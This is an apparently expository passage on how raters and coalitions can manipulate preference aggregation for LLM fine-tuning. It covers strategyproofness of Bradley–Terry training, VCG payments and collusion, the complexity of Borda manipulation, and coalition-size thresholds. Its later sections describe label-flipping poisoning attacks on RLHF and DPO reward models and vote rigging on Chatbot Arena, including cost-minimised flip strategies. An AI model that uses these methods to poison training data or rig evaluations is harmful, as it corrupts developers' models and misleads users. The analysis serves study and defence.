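Some systems do ask raters for numbers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers navigation apps whose users report the probability that one of two answers about traffic is better. Taking the median of the reports prevents both individual and joint manipulation if each user wants the result on that question to be near their own view.

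The median also has a drawback here, because it never gives more weight to users who prove more accurate. Hao and Duan prove that its accumulated shortfall compared with the best user can grow in proportion to time. Their alternative adjusts each user's weight after road sensors show the true conditions, and its shortfall grows only with the square root of time. For questions of taste, no later measurement shows which answer was right.

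In standard RLHF, raters give binary answers, and the loss is logistic. Dekel and colleagues note that their negative theorem does not cover a loss of the form ln(1 + exp(|error|)), because it never grows faster than a straight line. With numeric labels, however, a person can still gain by misreporting under this loss, as in the earlier two-person example. If the true values are 2 and 0, the fit is 1, and the first person can move it to 2 by reporting 4.

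Raters cannot exaggerate in that way when their answers are binary. Suppose each rater i makes one comparison and wants to maximise the margin sᵢ, the reward model's score for their preferred output minus its score for the other. An honest answer adds log(1 + exp(−sᵢ)) to the Bradley–Terry loss, and a reversed answer adds log(1 + exp(sᵢ)), which is larger by sᵢ.

When a coalition reverses its answers, it adds the sum of its members' margins to the loss, so training pushes that sum down. If the best fit is unique and the reversal changes it, the sum must fall, and at least one person who reversed an answer is worse off. Under these conditions, pooled Bradley–Terry training is group strategyproof in the strong form. This argument, which does not come from Dekel and colleagues, works even for neural networks, whose possible outputs do not generally form a convex class. But it requires that training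 find the exact minimum of the loss and that each rater care only about their own comparison.

The example of 100 raters and three outputs shows why the last requirement matters. The forty supporters of b reversed their answers about a and c, which lowered the model's margin for a over c. They accepted this because they cared more about the margin between a and b.

### Raters with many items

RLHF raters usually answer many questions, which also weakens the guarantees for absolute error. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, the model must learn a single number. One person has the labels 1, 1 and 0, and another has 0, 0 and 1. The labels are evenly split, and the tie-breaking rule returns 0, which is wrong for two of the first person's three labels. If she reports her 0 as a 1, the model learns 1, which is wrong for only one of her true labels.

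A rater can gain by making her labels agree with the single number that suits her best. A rule called project-and-fit does this for everyone automatically. It fits a model to each person's labels separately, replaces those labels with the model's predictions, and then fits one model to all the new labels. When the model is a single number or has one coefficient and no intercept, individuals cannot gain by misreporting. The total absolute error is at most three times the minimum, and no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

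Project-and-fit needs a further condition to be group strategyproof in the strong form, as Dekel and colleagues describe it. Suppose Ann has labels 0 and 10, Ben has 10 and 10, and Carol has 0 and 0. Any number from 0 to 10 suits Ann equally well, and the rule replaces both her labels with 0 and returns 0. If she reports 10 twice, it returns 10, which helps Ben and leaves Ann no worse off. Balkanski and Zhu avoid this problem in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (2024) by requiring each person to have an odd number of labels, which guarantees a unique median.

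They also let the learner start with a guess about the best answer, such as a forecast from another source. The rule replaces each person's labels with their median, adds a fixed number of copies of the guess, and takes the median of all these values. The parameter γ, between 0 and 2, controls the weight of the guess, and smaller values give it more. The total error is at most 1 + γ times the minimum if the guess is right and at most 1 + 4/γ times the minimum if it is wrong. With γ = 1/2, these limits are 1.5 and 9. The copies act like phantom voters, so the rule still resists groups when everyone has an odd number of labels.

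One person can manipulate project-and-fit even when the model has only two coefficients. In another of Dekel and colleagues' examples, one person wants a line through (0, 0) and (4, 1), and another wants one through (1, 1) and (2, 0). If both report honestly, the rule returns the line y = x/4, which gives the second person an average error of 5/8. If he claims to want (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), the rule returns the flat line y = 1, and his average error falls to 1/2. Dekel and colleagues conjecture that when a model has at least two coefficients and each person has at least three labels, only dictatorships can be strategyproof while allowing every model to be chosen.

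The difficulty remains when labels are binary. Balkanski and Zhu consider people who label the same items as 0 or 1, where the learner must choose from a set of three or more permitted patterns of labels. A reward model faces a similar restriction, because its parameters allow only some patterns of answers across comparisons. Without advice, a deterministic strategyproof rule's error could grow in proportion to the number of people. Balkanski and Zhu prove that if correct advice lets such a rule avoid this growth, then wrong advice can make its error arbitrarily many times the minimum.

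### Caring about the whole policy

Raters also care about prompts that they never see during training. Dekel and colleagues model this by assuming that each person cares about a range of inputs and that their training examples are drawn at random from that range. With enough examples, a rule that is group strategyproof for the sampled inputs is approximately group strategyproof for the full range, meaning that any coalition that misreports has at least one member who gains at most ε. The number of examples each person needs grows in proportion to 1/ε².

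So two problems are greater than unseen prompts alone: raters care about many predictions at once, and there may be no useful rule to start from for models with more than one coefficient.

Forecasting fits the one-prediction condition better than chatbot training does. The fashion chain Zara used regression to predict demand at its shops, based partly on managers' requests, and each manager cared mainly about supplies to their own shop. Dekel and colleagues quote operations researchers who worked with Zara and believed that managers often asked for more than they needed. A chatbot user, by contrast, may care about accuracy, tone and length across thousands of questions.

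### Payments that make honesty worthwhile

Money offers a way around these restrictions. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, asks people how much each outcome is worth to them and chooses the one with the highest total. Each person then pays for the loss they impose on others:

payment = others' highest possible total without this person − others' total at the chosen outcome.

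The first term does not depend on the person's own report. After paying, the person is left with their own value plus the others' reported total, minus that first term. The rule chooses the outcome with the highest reported total, so an honest report makes it choose the outcome that leaves the person best off.

Dekel and colleagues show that VCG payments work with any loss function and any number of labels per person. With enough training examples, no individual can gain more than a small amount by misreporting.

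*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of the rule to language models. Several groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider trains a policy to maximise the total reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

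Without payments, groups usually have a reason to misreport. For example, a group that assigns some reward to every output can gain by understating how much it values its least favourite output. Sun and colleagues prove that VCG payments, with the training penalty included in the totals, make honesty the best choice for each group. If reward estimates are off by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

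The researchers tested the payments on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and another wanted funny ones. In a second, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both strategies led to models the group liked better, but the payments rose enough that honesty gave the best net result in every case tested. To save computing power, the researchers chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

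Calculating the payments exactly takes a lot of compute, because the provider must retrain the model without each group in turn, which means ten additional training runs for ten groups. Sun and colleagues suggest either stopping those runs early, which preserves the incentive to be honest but can make some payments negative, or using checkpoints saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee.

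### How two people avoid paying

Suppose A and B each value outcome x at 10, and C values outcome y at 30. All other values are 0. The table shows what happens when A and B inflate their claims. Net value is a person's true value for the outcome minus their payment.

| Claims by A and B for x | Outcome | Payments by A, B and C | Net values for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | y | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0, 10 |
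| 40 and 10 | x | 20, 0, 0 | −10, 10, 0 |
| 40 and 40 | x | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |

If A alone claims 40, x wins. Without her claim, C's 30 would beat B's 10, so she pays the difference of 20 for something worth 10 to her. When A and B both claim 40, x would still win if either claim were removed, so neither appears to have imposed a loss on anyone and neither pays. Total value falls from 30 to 20, and the provider's income falls from 20 to zero.

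A and B can also gain by claiming less than 40. If each claims an amount v between 15 and 30, x wins and each pays 30 − v, and both gain as long as v is above 20. If claims have no upper limit, any two people can do this against any number of others by each claiming more for their preferred outcome than everyone else together claims for any alternative.

Sun and colleagues' mechanism limits rewards to between 0 and 1, but groups can still gain by colluding. Suppose two groups have 10 members each and a third has 9, and ignore the training penalty. Members of the first two groups value output x at 1 and output y at 0.8. Members of the third value y at 1 and x at 0. If everyone reports honestly, y wins by 25 to 20, and each of the first two groups gets 8 without paying. If only one of those two groups reports y as worth 0, x wins, but that group pays 7 and is left with 3. If both do, x wins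 by 20 to 9, neither pays, and each gets 10. Sun and colleagues do not consider coalitions, so this example is a calculation from their payment rule.

The provider cannot easily fix this by changing the payments. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of training methods, any payments that make honesty each group's best choice can differ from VCG payments only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report, though it can depend on the reports of the group's partners.

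Auctions offer a partial comparison. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) concludes that collusion greatly reduces total value in VCG auctions only when coalitions are large. Colluding buyers in those auctions understate their values to lower prices, and they do not obtain more items. A trained model is shared, however, so A and B have a reason to overstate their values and change everyone's outcome.

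Researchers who design electricity auctions, in which sellers name their prices, try to stop only some coalitions. *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) points out that no mechanism can prevent all sellers from raising their prices together. That paper and *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) instead aim to stop collusion among bidders who would lose if they bid honestly. A and B are in the same position, because they would lose to C if they made honest claims.

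Payments also suit some raters better than others. Sun and colleagues have in mind groups of customers, who already expect to pay for a shared model. Annotators expect to earn money, so a rule that sometimes charges them for influencing the result would be hard to introduce. Dekel and colleagues warn that charging internet users may be completely infeasible, and Hao and Duan consider it too costly to settle a payment with mobile users after every query.

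## How hard it is to compute a joint misreport

Two people who inflate their claims under VCG payments have little to compute, since each only needs to report a large enough number. Under other rules, a coalition may have to search a vast number of ballot combinations to find one that works. Some researchers have hoped that this difficulty would protect elections.

### The coalitional manipulation problem

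The coalitional manipulation problem is to decide whether a coalition of a given size can fill in its ballots so that option d wins, given everyone else's ballots. Ties usually count as wins for d. The problem doesn't take into account the members' own preferences, but they can look for a profitable misreport by solving it for each option they all prefer to the one that would win if they reported honestly.

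The problem assumes that the coalition knows all the other ballots. Narodytska and Walsh (2014), in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, accept that this can be unrealistic but point out that if a problem is hard with full knowledge, it is also hard with uncertainty. But a problem that is easy with full knowledge may be hard for a coalition that has to guess.

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. For most voting rules, coalitional manipulation belongs to NP, because checking whether a proposed set of ballots works only requires counting the votes. A problem is NP-hard if an easy method for solving it would make every problem in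 NP easy. Many scheduling and packing problems are NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that none of these is easy.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost every voting rule can be manipulated. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that computational difficulty might still prevent manipulation. Their reasoning, as Yang and Guo (2013) explain in *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems*, is that people may give up on manipulating an election if it is too hard to work out how.

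### Easy rules and hard rules

The table shows how hard the problem is for some common rules when every vote counts equally.

| Rule | One member | Two members |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Schulze's rule | Easy | Easy |
| Borda count | Easy | NP-hard |
| Maximin | Easy | NP-hard |
| Single transferable vote | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Maximin elects the option whose worst pairwise result is best. Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choices. Schulze's rule, which Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation use, compares chains of pairwise wins, measuring each chain's strength by its weakest win.

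For Schulze's rule, the problem is easy for a coalition of any size. In *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013) proved that if a coalition can make d win at all, it can do so with every member casting the same ballot.

The Borda count was one of the last common voting rules for which the difficulty of computing a joint misreport was unknown. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* that the problem is NP-hard for a coalition of two, and Betzler and co-authors proved the same result that year.

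Computing a joint misreport under Borda is hard even with three options if votes have different weights, as Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved in 2007. Narodytska and Walsh give a short proof for a variant in which voters may rank fewer options but then award fewer points. Suppose options a and b each have 45 points, and five members with weights 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 want p to win. A full ballot gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, multiplied by the voter's weight. If every member ranks p first, p gets 60 points, so a and b can each gain at most 15 more without overtaking p. The members must therefore split into two groups of equal weight, such as 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, with one ranking a second and the other ranking b second. Ranking p alone does not help, because p then receives only one point per unit of weight.

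Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard. Five members can be split in only 32 ways, but each new member doubles that number.

The difficulty also depends on the ballot format. Narodytska and Walsh show that if a voter can rank p alone and still give it full points, the problem becomes trivial, because every coalition member does that.

### Why two members must coordinate their ballots

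Davies and colleagues give an example of a Borda election with four options, in which each ballot awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. One honest voter has ranked the options c, a, b, d, and another has ranked them b, c, a, d. The coalition wants d to win, but d has no points so far.

A greedy method builds the coalition's ballots one at a time. Each ballot puts d first and then ranks the other options from lowest to highest current score.

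| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| After first ballot: d, a, b, c | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| After second ballot: d, a, b, c | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| After third ballot: d, c, b, a | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The greedy method needs three members, but two are enough. If both rank d first, d gets 6 points, so a can take at most 3 more points, b at most 2 and c at most 1. These limits add up to 6, which is the number of points that the two ballots must give to a, b and c, so each of the three must receive exactly its limit.

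Option d wins only if one member casts the ballot d, a, c, b and the other casts d, b, a, c. All four options then have 6 points, and d wins the tie. If both members cast the first ballot, a and c finish with 7 points. If both cast the second, b finishes with 8. The members must therefore agree on who casts which ballot, as well as on d.

The greedy method fails with two members because it settles the first ballot without considering the second. After the first ballot, each rival can take only one more point, but the second ballot must give two points to one of them.

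For a single member, the greedy method finds a successful misreport whenever one exists. It gives the fewest points to the rival with the smallest gap, the next fewest to the rival with the next smallest gap, and so on. With two members, the combined points from both ballots have to fit the gaps. Davies and colleagues prove that finding such a pair of ballots is as hard as a known NP-hard problem, which is to find two orderings of the numbers 1 to n that add up, position by position, to a given list of totals. With ten rivals, each member can order them in about 3.6 million ways, which makes about 13 trillion pairs of ballots.

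### Why worst-case hardness protects little

NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm solves every case, unless every problem in NP has one. But a coalition needs to solve only its own case, and it may not need the best solution.

Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that the greedy method for Borda never needs more than one member beyond the minimum. The hardness result therefore does not stop a coalition that has one member to spare. When votes have weights, a similar method succeeds if the coalition gains one extra member with as much weight as its heaviest member.

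Davies and colleagues also tested two methods that share out the points among the rivals before dividing them into ballots. This division is always possible if each rival receives as many numbers as there are members and each number is used that many times. Largest Fit gives the largest remaining number to the rival with the most room. Average Fit also takes into account how many numbers each rival has yet to receive.

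The researchers generated random elections with 4 to 128 options and checked how often each method found the smallest possible coalition.

| Method | Unrelated ballots | Similar ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 75% | 76% |
| Largest Fit | 83% | 42% |
| Average Fit | 99% | Over 99% |

Largest Fit did badly in the elections with similar ballots, where the second ballot had a 50% chance of matching the first, and there is no upper limit on how many extra members it can need. In elections with 128 options and unrelated ballots, Average Fit found the minimum 98% of the time and the greedy method 66%. All these elections came from random models, so they do not show how often the methods would succeed with real voters, but nothing in the results suggests that hard cases are common.

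Exact solutions are also feasible when there are few options. The number of steps in Yang and Guo's method for two-member coalitions grows roughly as 8 to the power of the number of rivals. For ten rivals, that is about a billion steps, far fewer than the 13 trillion possible pairs of ballots. Yang and Guo also show that the two-member problem is easy when preferences are single-peaked.

Large coalitions have an even simpler solution. Shen, Tang and Deng (2020), in *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*, consider two members facing two honest voters. Each member reverses a different honest voter's ballot and then moves d to the top. With z options, an honest ballot and its reverse together give every option z − 1 points, and moving d up can only lower its rivals' scores. Each rival therefore gets at most 2(z − 1) points in total, and d gets that many from the two members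 alone. The same argument works for any coalition at least as large as the rest of the electorate.

If one of the two honest votes counts for even slightly more than the others, the problem becomes NP-hard. Shen and colleagues conjecture that Borda manipulation is hard exactly when the coalition has less total weight than the honest voters. Most coalitions of raters would have less, so they would need either approximate methods or a small number of options.

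### Separate comparisons are easier than rankings

With pooled training, scores follow the Borda count if raters compare all pairs equally often and each output has its own score. But the hardness result for Borda does not apply here, because raters who answer separate comparisons do not have to submit a ranking.

In the four-option example, the greedy method left each rival room for one more point after the first ballot. No ranking can give a, b and c one point each, but a rater comparing pairs can, by choosing a over b, b over c and c over a. If she also chooses d every time it appears, all four outputs finish with 6 wins, so two members are enough after all.

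In general, the coalition has to choose the winner of each comparison between two rivals while keeping every rival's total within its gap. This is a network-flow problem, which can be solved efficiently for any number of members and outputs. The Borda problem is therefore hard because every ballot must be a ranking. The same difficulty would return if raters ranked several outputs at once, but a rater is unlikely to rank more than a handful of outputs for one prompt.

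Weights also matter less in this setting. A rater who answers more comparisons has more influence, but she can favour a in some answers and b in others, whereas each member in the example with weights had to give all their second-place points to the same option.

### Moving a reward model towards a target

When a reward model shares parameters across prompts, the coalition is trying to shift the whole reward function rather than make one option win. Any answer a rater gives can affect many scores.

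Recent work on label changes in preference learning formalizes this problem. Most of it assumes an outside attacker who can change any answer in the data. A coalition controls only its members' answers, but much of the mathematics is the same.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. As before, let v be the difference in features between the two outputs in a comparison, and let p be the share of answers that favour the first. The fitted weights w then match predicted to observed answers on each feature:

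Σ σ(w · v) v = Σ p v.

The answers affect the fit only through the sum on the right, which contains one number per feature. Two different sets of answers with the same sum produce the same reward model. So if answers p* would produce the model the coalition wants, it can use any changes ζ for which

Σ ζ v = Σ (p* − p) v, with every p + ζ between 0 and 1.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show that finding the smallest such changes is a convex optimisation problem. If the aim is to minimise the total size of the changes, it is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear, and is easy to solve. A coalition can change only its own members' answers, so ζ must be zero for everyone else's. The problem is still linear with this constraint, but it may have no solution.

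Kusaka and colleagues also bound the minimum cost. Let q be the part of p* − p that affects the sum, which is its projection onto the space spanned by the features. The cost is at least

Σ q² / max |q|,

and at most the total size of p* − p. For example, suppose 100 comparisons all have the same v, and a plan would change 30 answers in one direction and 10 in the other. Only the net change of 20 matters, so q is 0.2 for every comparison. The lower bound is 100 × 0.04 / 0.2 = 20, half the cost of the original plan. In their experiments, such savings were greatest when the model had few features relative to the amount of data, because many different changes then have the same effect.

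These results assume that the attacker knows the labels and can set each probability p to any value, and that training finds the exact minimum of the expected loss.

### Whole answers and hardness

A real rater must choose one output or the other. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this binary choice for direct preference optimisation, using a policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on features. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and strength of the data's pull on the parameters. Switching an answer changes this gradient by a vector that does not depend on the current parameters. The problem is then to choose a set of answers to switch whose vectors add up to a required total. The paper shows that the same property holds for reward models that are weighted sums of features.

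Yang and colleagues state that this selection problem is NP-hard in general. With a single feature, it becomes subset-sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total.

This hardness comes from having to hit the target very precisely with whole answers. But if each answer starts as a definite choice and the model has k features, the linear programme that allows fractional answers has an optimal solution in which at most k answers are fractional. With 50,000 answers and 1,000 features, at least 98% of the answers in that solution are whole, and rounding the rest usually misses the target by a small amount. A coalition with only a few hundred answers would benefit less, since all of them could be fractional.

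No one seems to have proved a hardness theorem for the problem a coalition of raters faces, which is whether they can change their answers so that every member prefers the trained policy to the one honest answers would produce. The result for exact targets does not settle this, because many policies might suit the members better than the honest one. It also does not cover neural reward models whose features change during training.

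### Limits that do not depend on computation

Some limits on a coalition hold however much computing power it has. Let g be the gradient of the honest loss at the target parameters, which measures how strongly the honest data pull away from the target, and let B be the most that one switched answer can change the gradient. Reaching the target exactly requires at least |g| / B switched answers. Suppose 100 comparisons between two outputs split 60–40, and the coalition wants the scores that a 40–60 split would produce. At that target, g corresponds to an excess of 20 answers for the first output, and each switch removes one, so the coalition needs 20 switches.

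Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no set of K switched answers can succeed. One depends on μ, the greatest overlap in direction between the effects of any two answers, from 0 for perpendicular effects to 1 for parallel ones. Reaching the target exactly is impossible if

|g|² > B² (K + μK(K − 1)).

Switching 100 answers can move the gradient at most 10 times as far as the strongest single switch if μ is 0, and at most 100 times as far if μ is 1. In a random sample of 401 comparisons from a dataset of human preferences, μ was about 0.81, which gives a limit of 90 times. For data like these, the condition rules out little more than the simpler bound does.

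*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bounds how far K switched answers can move the policy if training leaves out the K comparisons with the largest potential effects. The limit on the change in parameters is roughly proportional to K divided by the total number of comparisons, and it is higher when the loss is flatter. No choice of K answers, however clever, can exceed this limit. The result assumes that the parameters stay within a bounded region. Leaving out comparisons also changes what the model learns from honest raters.

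Adding comparisons is a different problem from changing them. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) shows how many added comparisons are enough to reach a target, with upper bounds that grow in proportion to the existing data. These upper bounds do not show that an attacker needs that many comparisons, although Yang and colleagues describe the result that way. The paper's lower bound for direct preference optimisation becomes weaker as the existing data grow. The paper also assumes that the attacker can design the outputs being compared, which raters usually cannot do.

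### What the members would need to know

A coalition in a Borda election gets nothing if it falls one point short. A trained policy usually responds gradually, so a coalition can gain something from partial success. In the earlier example with 100 raters, even a single defector had some effect, and the members only had to identify their favourite's main rival, not solve an optimisation problem.

For small changes, each switched answer shifts a member's expected reward by a nearly fixed amount, whatever the other members do, so the coalition has no gaps it must fill exactly and much less need to decide who gives which answer. This is less true when β is small, because a slight shortfall can matter as much as it does in an election.

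Lack of information is a more serious obstacle. Raters do not normally see one another's answers, the features the model uses or the settings of the training run. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features exactly. Without such knowledge, coalition members may waste their answers on a rival output that was never going to win, or raise the score of an output they like even less.

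Training also involves randomness, so two runs on the same answers can produce different models, and members may not be able to tell from a single run whether the misreport helped. They could still gain on average, but they would have trouble learning from experience which misreports work.

Neural models make prediction harder. When the features change during training, the effect of switching an answer depends on the model's current parameters. Yang and colleagues can then describe the effect only near a chosen target, with no guarantee that training will end there. If developers train a separate reward model, they then use its scores to train the policy, and the result also depends on the starting model and the optimisation method. Even a coalition that could calculate its effect on the reward model might not be able to predict how the finished system would behave.

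## How large a group must be to change the result

A coalition that knows how to misreport still fails if it has too few members. The number it needs depends mainly on how close the honest result is. When opinion is evenly divided, that number grows with the square root of the number of voters, and when one option has a clear lead, it is a fixed share of the voters.

### The square-root threshold

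Suppose 10,000 people vote by plurality, and each independently picks a or b with equal probability. The margin averages zero, but its typical distance from zero (the standard deviation) is √10,000 = 100 votes. The margin is under 100 votes about two thirds of the time and almost never over 300.

If we add a coalition whose members are the only supporters of a third option, c, and prefer b to a, they may overturn a lead for a by all voting for b, as in the earlier plurality example. Ten members overturn such a lead 8% of the time, 100 members 68%, and 300 members 99.7%.

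Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a general version for scoring rules, which award points by rank and include plurality and the Borda count. Let n be the number of honest voters and k the number of coalition members. The gap in points between two options is a sum of n independent terms, so its spread is proportional to √n. The coalition can close a gap of at most k times the points for first place. The chance that honest ballots leave a gap that small is at most a constant times k/√n. If k grows more slowly than √n, this chance falls to zero as the electorate grows. The proof requires independent votes and a fixed number of options, but the probability of casting each ballot may differ between voters.

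Xia and Conitzer's *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008) extended the result to almost every common voting rule, including single transferable vote. If a coalition grows in proportion to nᵖ, where n is the number of voters and p is below 1/2, its chance of being able to manipulate the election shrinks at least as fast as n^(p − 1/2). With p = 1/4, for example, going from 10,000 voters to 100 million makes the coalition ten times larger and the upper bound on that chance ten times smaller. Slinko, in *How Large Should a Coalition Be to Manipulate an Election?*, found the same rate for scoring rules when all rankings are equally likely.

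Neither result covers coalitions of about √n members. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) showed that the probability that a coalition of size c√n can change the winner rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as c increases. Toby Walsh had seen the same pattern in simulations for *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010). A coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen option win roughly half the time, and the transition did not become sharper in larger elections.

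Mossel and colleagues' proof that large coalitions are powerful applies to any rule that treats voters alike and gives every option at least some fixed chance of winning. The number of ballots that must change to make a given option b win varies little from one random election to another. Because this number is zero whenever b already wins, which happens with at least that fixed chance, it is rarely more than a few times √n, where n is the number of voters. A coalition several times larger than that will usually include enough voters of each kind of ballot to make the changes, and the rule ignores which voters make them.

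The proof's constants are very loose. For three options, equally likely rankings and a 95% chance of success, the paper's formula gives a coalition of about 464√n. With 10,000 voters that is 46,400 members, more than the electorate, and the formula gives a coalition smaller than the electorate only when there are over 215,000 voters. The plurality example, where 200 or 300 members are enough, is a better guide to the sizes involved.

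These theorems also address only a coalition's power to change the winner. To use that power, its members must agree on a change they all prefer. A random group of √n voters will include people who want different things, so the threshold is closer to a minimum size than a guarantee of success.

The scoring rule also affects how large a coalition must be, though it changes the constant more than the square-root growth. *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, by Pritchard and Slinko, compares scoring rules by the average size of the smallest coalition that can manipulate the result in a large electorate. The Borda count requires the largest coalitions when there are three or four options, but with five or more, a rule under which each voter approves half of the options requires larger ones. So where pooled training follows the Borda count, it is relatively resistant to manipulation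 by this measure when each prompt has only three or four outputs.

### When one option has a clear lead

In the plurality example, suppose each of the 10,000 other voters has a 52% chance of choosing a. The expected lead is now 400 votes, and its standard deviation is still about 100.

| Coalition members voting for b | b's chance of beating a, others split 50–50 | b's chance of beating a, others split 52–48 |
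|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 0.01% |
| 10 | 54% | Below 0.01% |
| 100 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 84% |
| 700 | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

With a million voters and the same split, the expected lead is 40,000 votes and the standard deviation is only 1,000. The coalition needs about 40,000 members, or 4% of the number of other voters, as before. The square root of the number of voters no longer determines the size needed, because the lead grows in proportion to the electorate and random variation grows more slowly.

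Procaccia and Rosenschein prove two results for n voters whose ballots are drawn from the same probability distribution. If one option has the highest expected score, a coalition whose share of the electorate shrinks toward zero as n grows almost never changes the result, even if the coalition is much larger than √n. If two or more options tie for the highest expected score, such a coalition can almost always choose which of them wins if it is much larger than √n, but it cannot elect any other option.

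An exact tie in expectation is a special case, and a coalition is less likely to change the result when public opinion is uncertain. Suppose a's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%. The margin then ranges roughly evenly from 1,000 votes against a to 1,000 votes in its favour. A coalition of 100 would overturn a's lead only about 10% of the time, compared with 68% when every voter tosses a coin. The coalition's chances also fall when events or shared tastes move many voters together.

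*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) analyzes coalition size without using probabilities. Roughly, a misreport is obvious if either its worst or its best possible result is better for the members than the corresponding result of honest voting. Suppose seven people vote by plurality and four of them rank c last. Two of the four rank a first and two rank b first. If they vote honestly, c may win with the other three votes. If all four vote for a, a is certain to win, so they can safely misreport without knowing the other ballots. The paper considers rules that use only first choices and never pick an option when everyone prefers another. With at least three options, dictatorship is the only such rule that no coalition smaller than the whole electorate can obviously manipulate.

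### From voters to comparisons

Suppose raters compare two outputs, and a coalition supplies a share s of the answers, all favouring output b. If a share p of the other raters' answers also favour b, b wins a majority when s + (1 − s)p is above 1/2, which means

s > (1/2 − p) / (1 − p).

The coalition needs about 2% of the answers if p is 0.49, 9% if p is 0.45, 17% if p is 0.4, and 29% if p is 0.3. These percentages do not depend on the size of the dataset. In the example with 100 raters and three outputs, 21 defectors were enough, and a larger group split in the same proportions would also require 21%.

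As in that example, a coalition below the threshold still affects the policy. Take p = 0.45, β = 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to produce either output. Without a coalition, the policy produces b 12% of the time. A coalition that supplies 1% of the answers raises this to 14%, one that supplies 5% raises it to 29%, and one that supplies 9.1% raises it to 50%. If the other raters were evenly divided, a 1% coalition would raise b's share from 50% to about 55%.

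The n in the square-root results is the number of independent opinions, so using the number of comparisons instead can make a dataset look more vulnerable than it is. Suppose 100 raters each answer 100 questions of the same kind, for a total of 10,000 answers. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the margin would have a standard deviation of 100 answers, which is as many as one rater gives. If instead each rater always answered according to one of two equally popular views, the standard deviation would be 1,000 answers, as many as ten raters give. A coalition would then need about ten times as many members to have the same chance of overturning the result.

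Some developers ask several raters to judge the same item and keep the majority answer. If they draw three raters at random for each item, and the coalition makes up 10% of a large pool, at least two of the three are members on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of items. With five raters per item, the coalition holds a majority on only 0.9% of items.

The coalition can decide an item without holding a majority of its raters. When an item has three raters, a single member decides the result whenever the other two disagree. If 45% of raters outside the coalition favour its answer, the coalition raises the share of items on which that answer wins from 43% to 51% with three raters, and from 41% to 51% with five. Larger panels reduce the number of items on which the coalition holds a majority, but they can increase its effect when honest opinion is closely divided.

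### Votes on a public leaderboard

The largest public test of how a small number of votes can change fitted scores uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) added simulated votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, fitted Bradley–Terry scores and recorded how far a chosen model rose.

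The researchers compared two broad strategies. In one, the manipulators acted only when the chosen model appeared. In the other, they used every vote, including votes on pairs without the chosen model, to improve its position relative to its closest rival. The table shows how far models rose from about 92nd place. Its figures for the first strategy come from the version in which manipulators abstained from all other comparisons.

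| Added votes | Places gained, votes on chosen model only | Places gained, votes on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 21–22 |

The researchers found that a few hundred votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. The smallest number in the table is 0.3% of the existing data. The first strategy is slow because, with 129 models drawn evenly, the chosen model appears in only about 78 of 5,000 new comparisons. The second strategy raised the chosen model five or six places even when that model appeared in none of the new comparisons.

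Adding 100,000 ordinary votes at the same time offered little protection, reducing the gain by about one place on average. The gap between neighbouring models mattered more. In further tests, GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place under every strategy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which started fifth, rose by at most one place. But an older version of GPT-4 rose from twelfth to fifth under one strategy.

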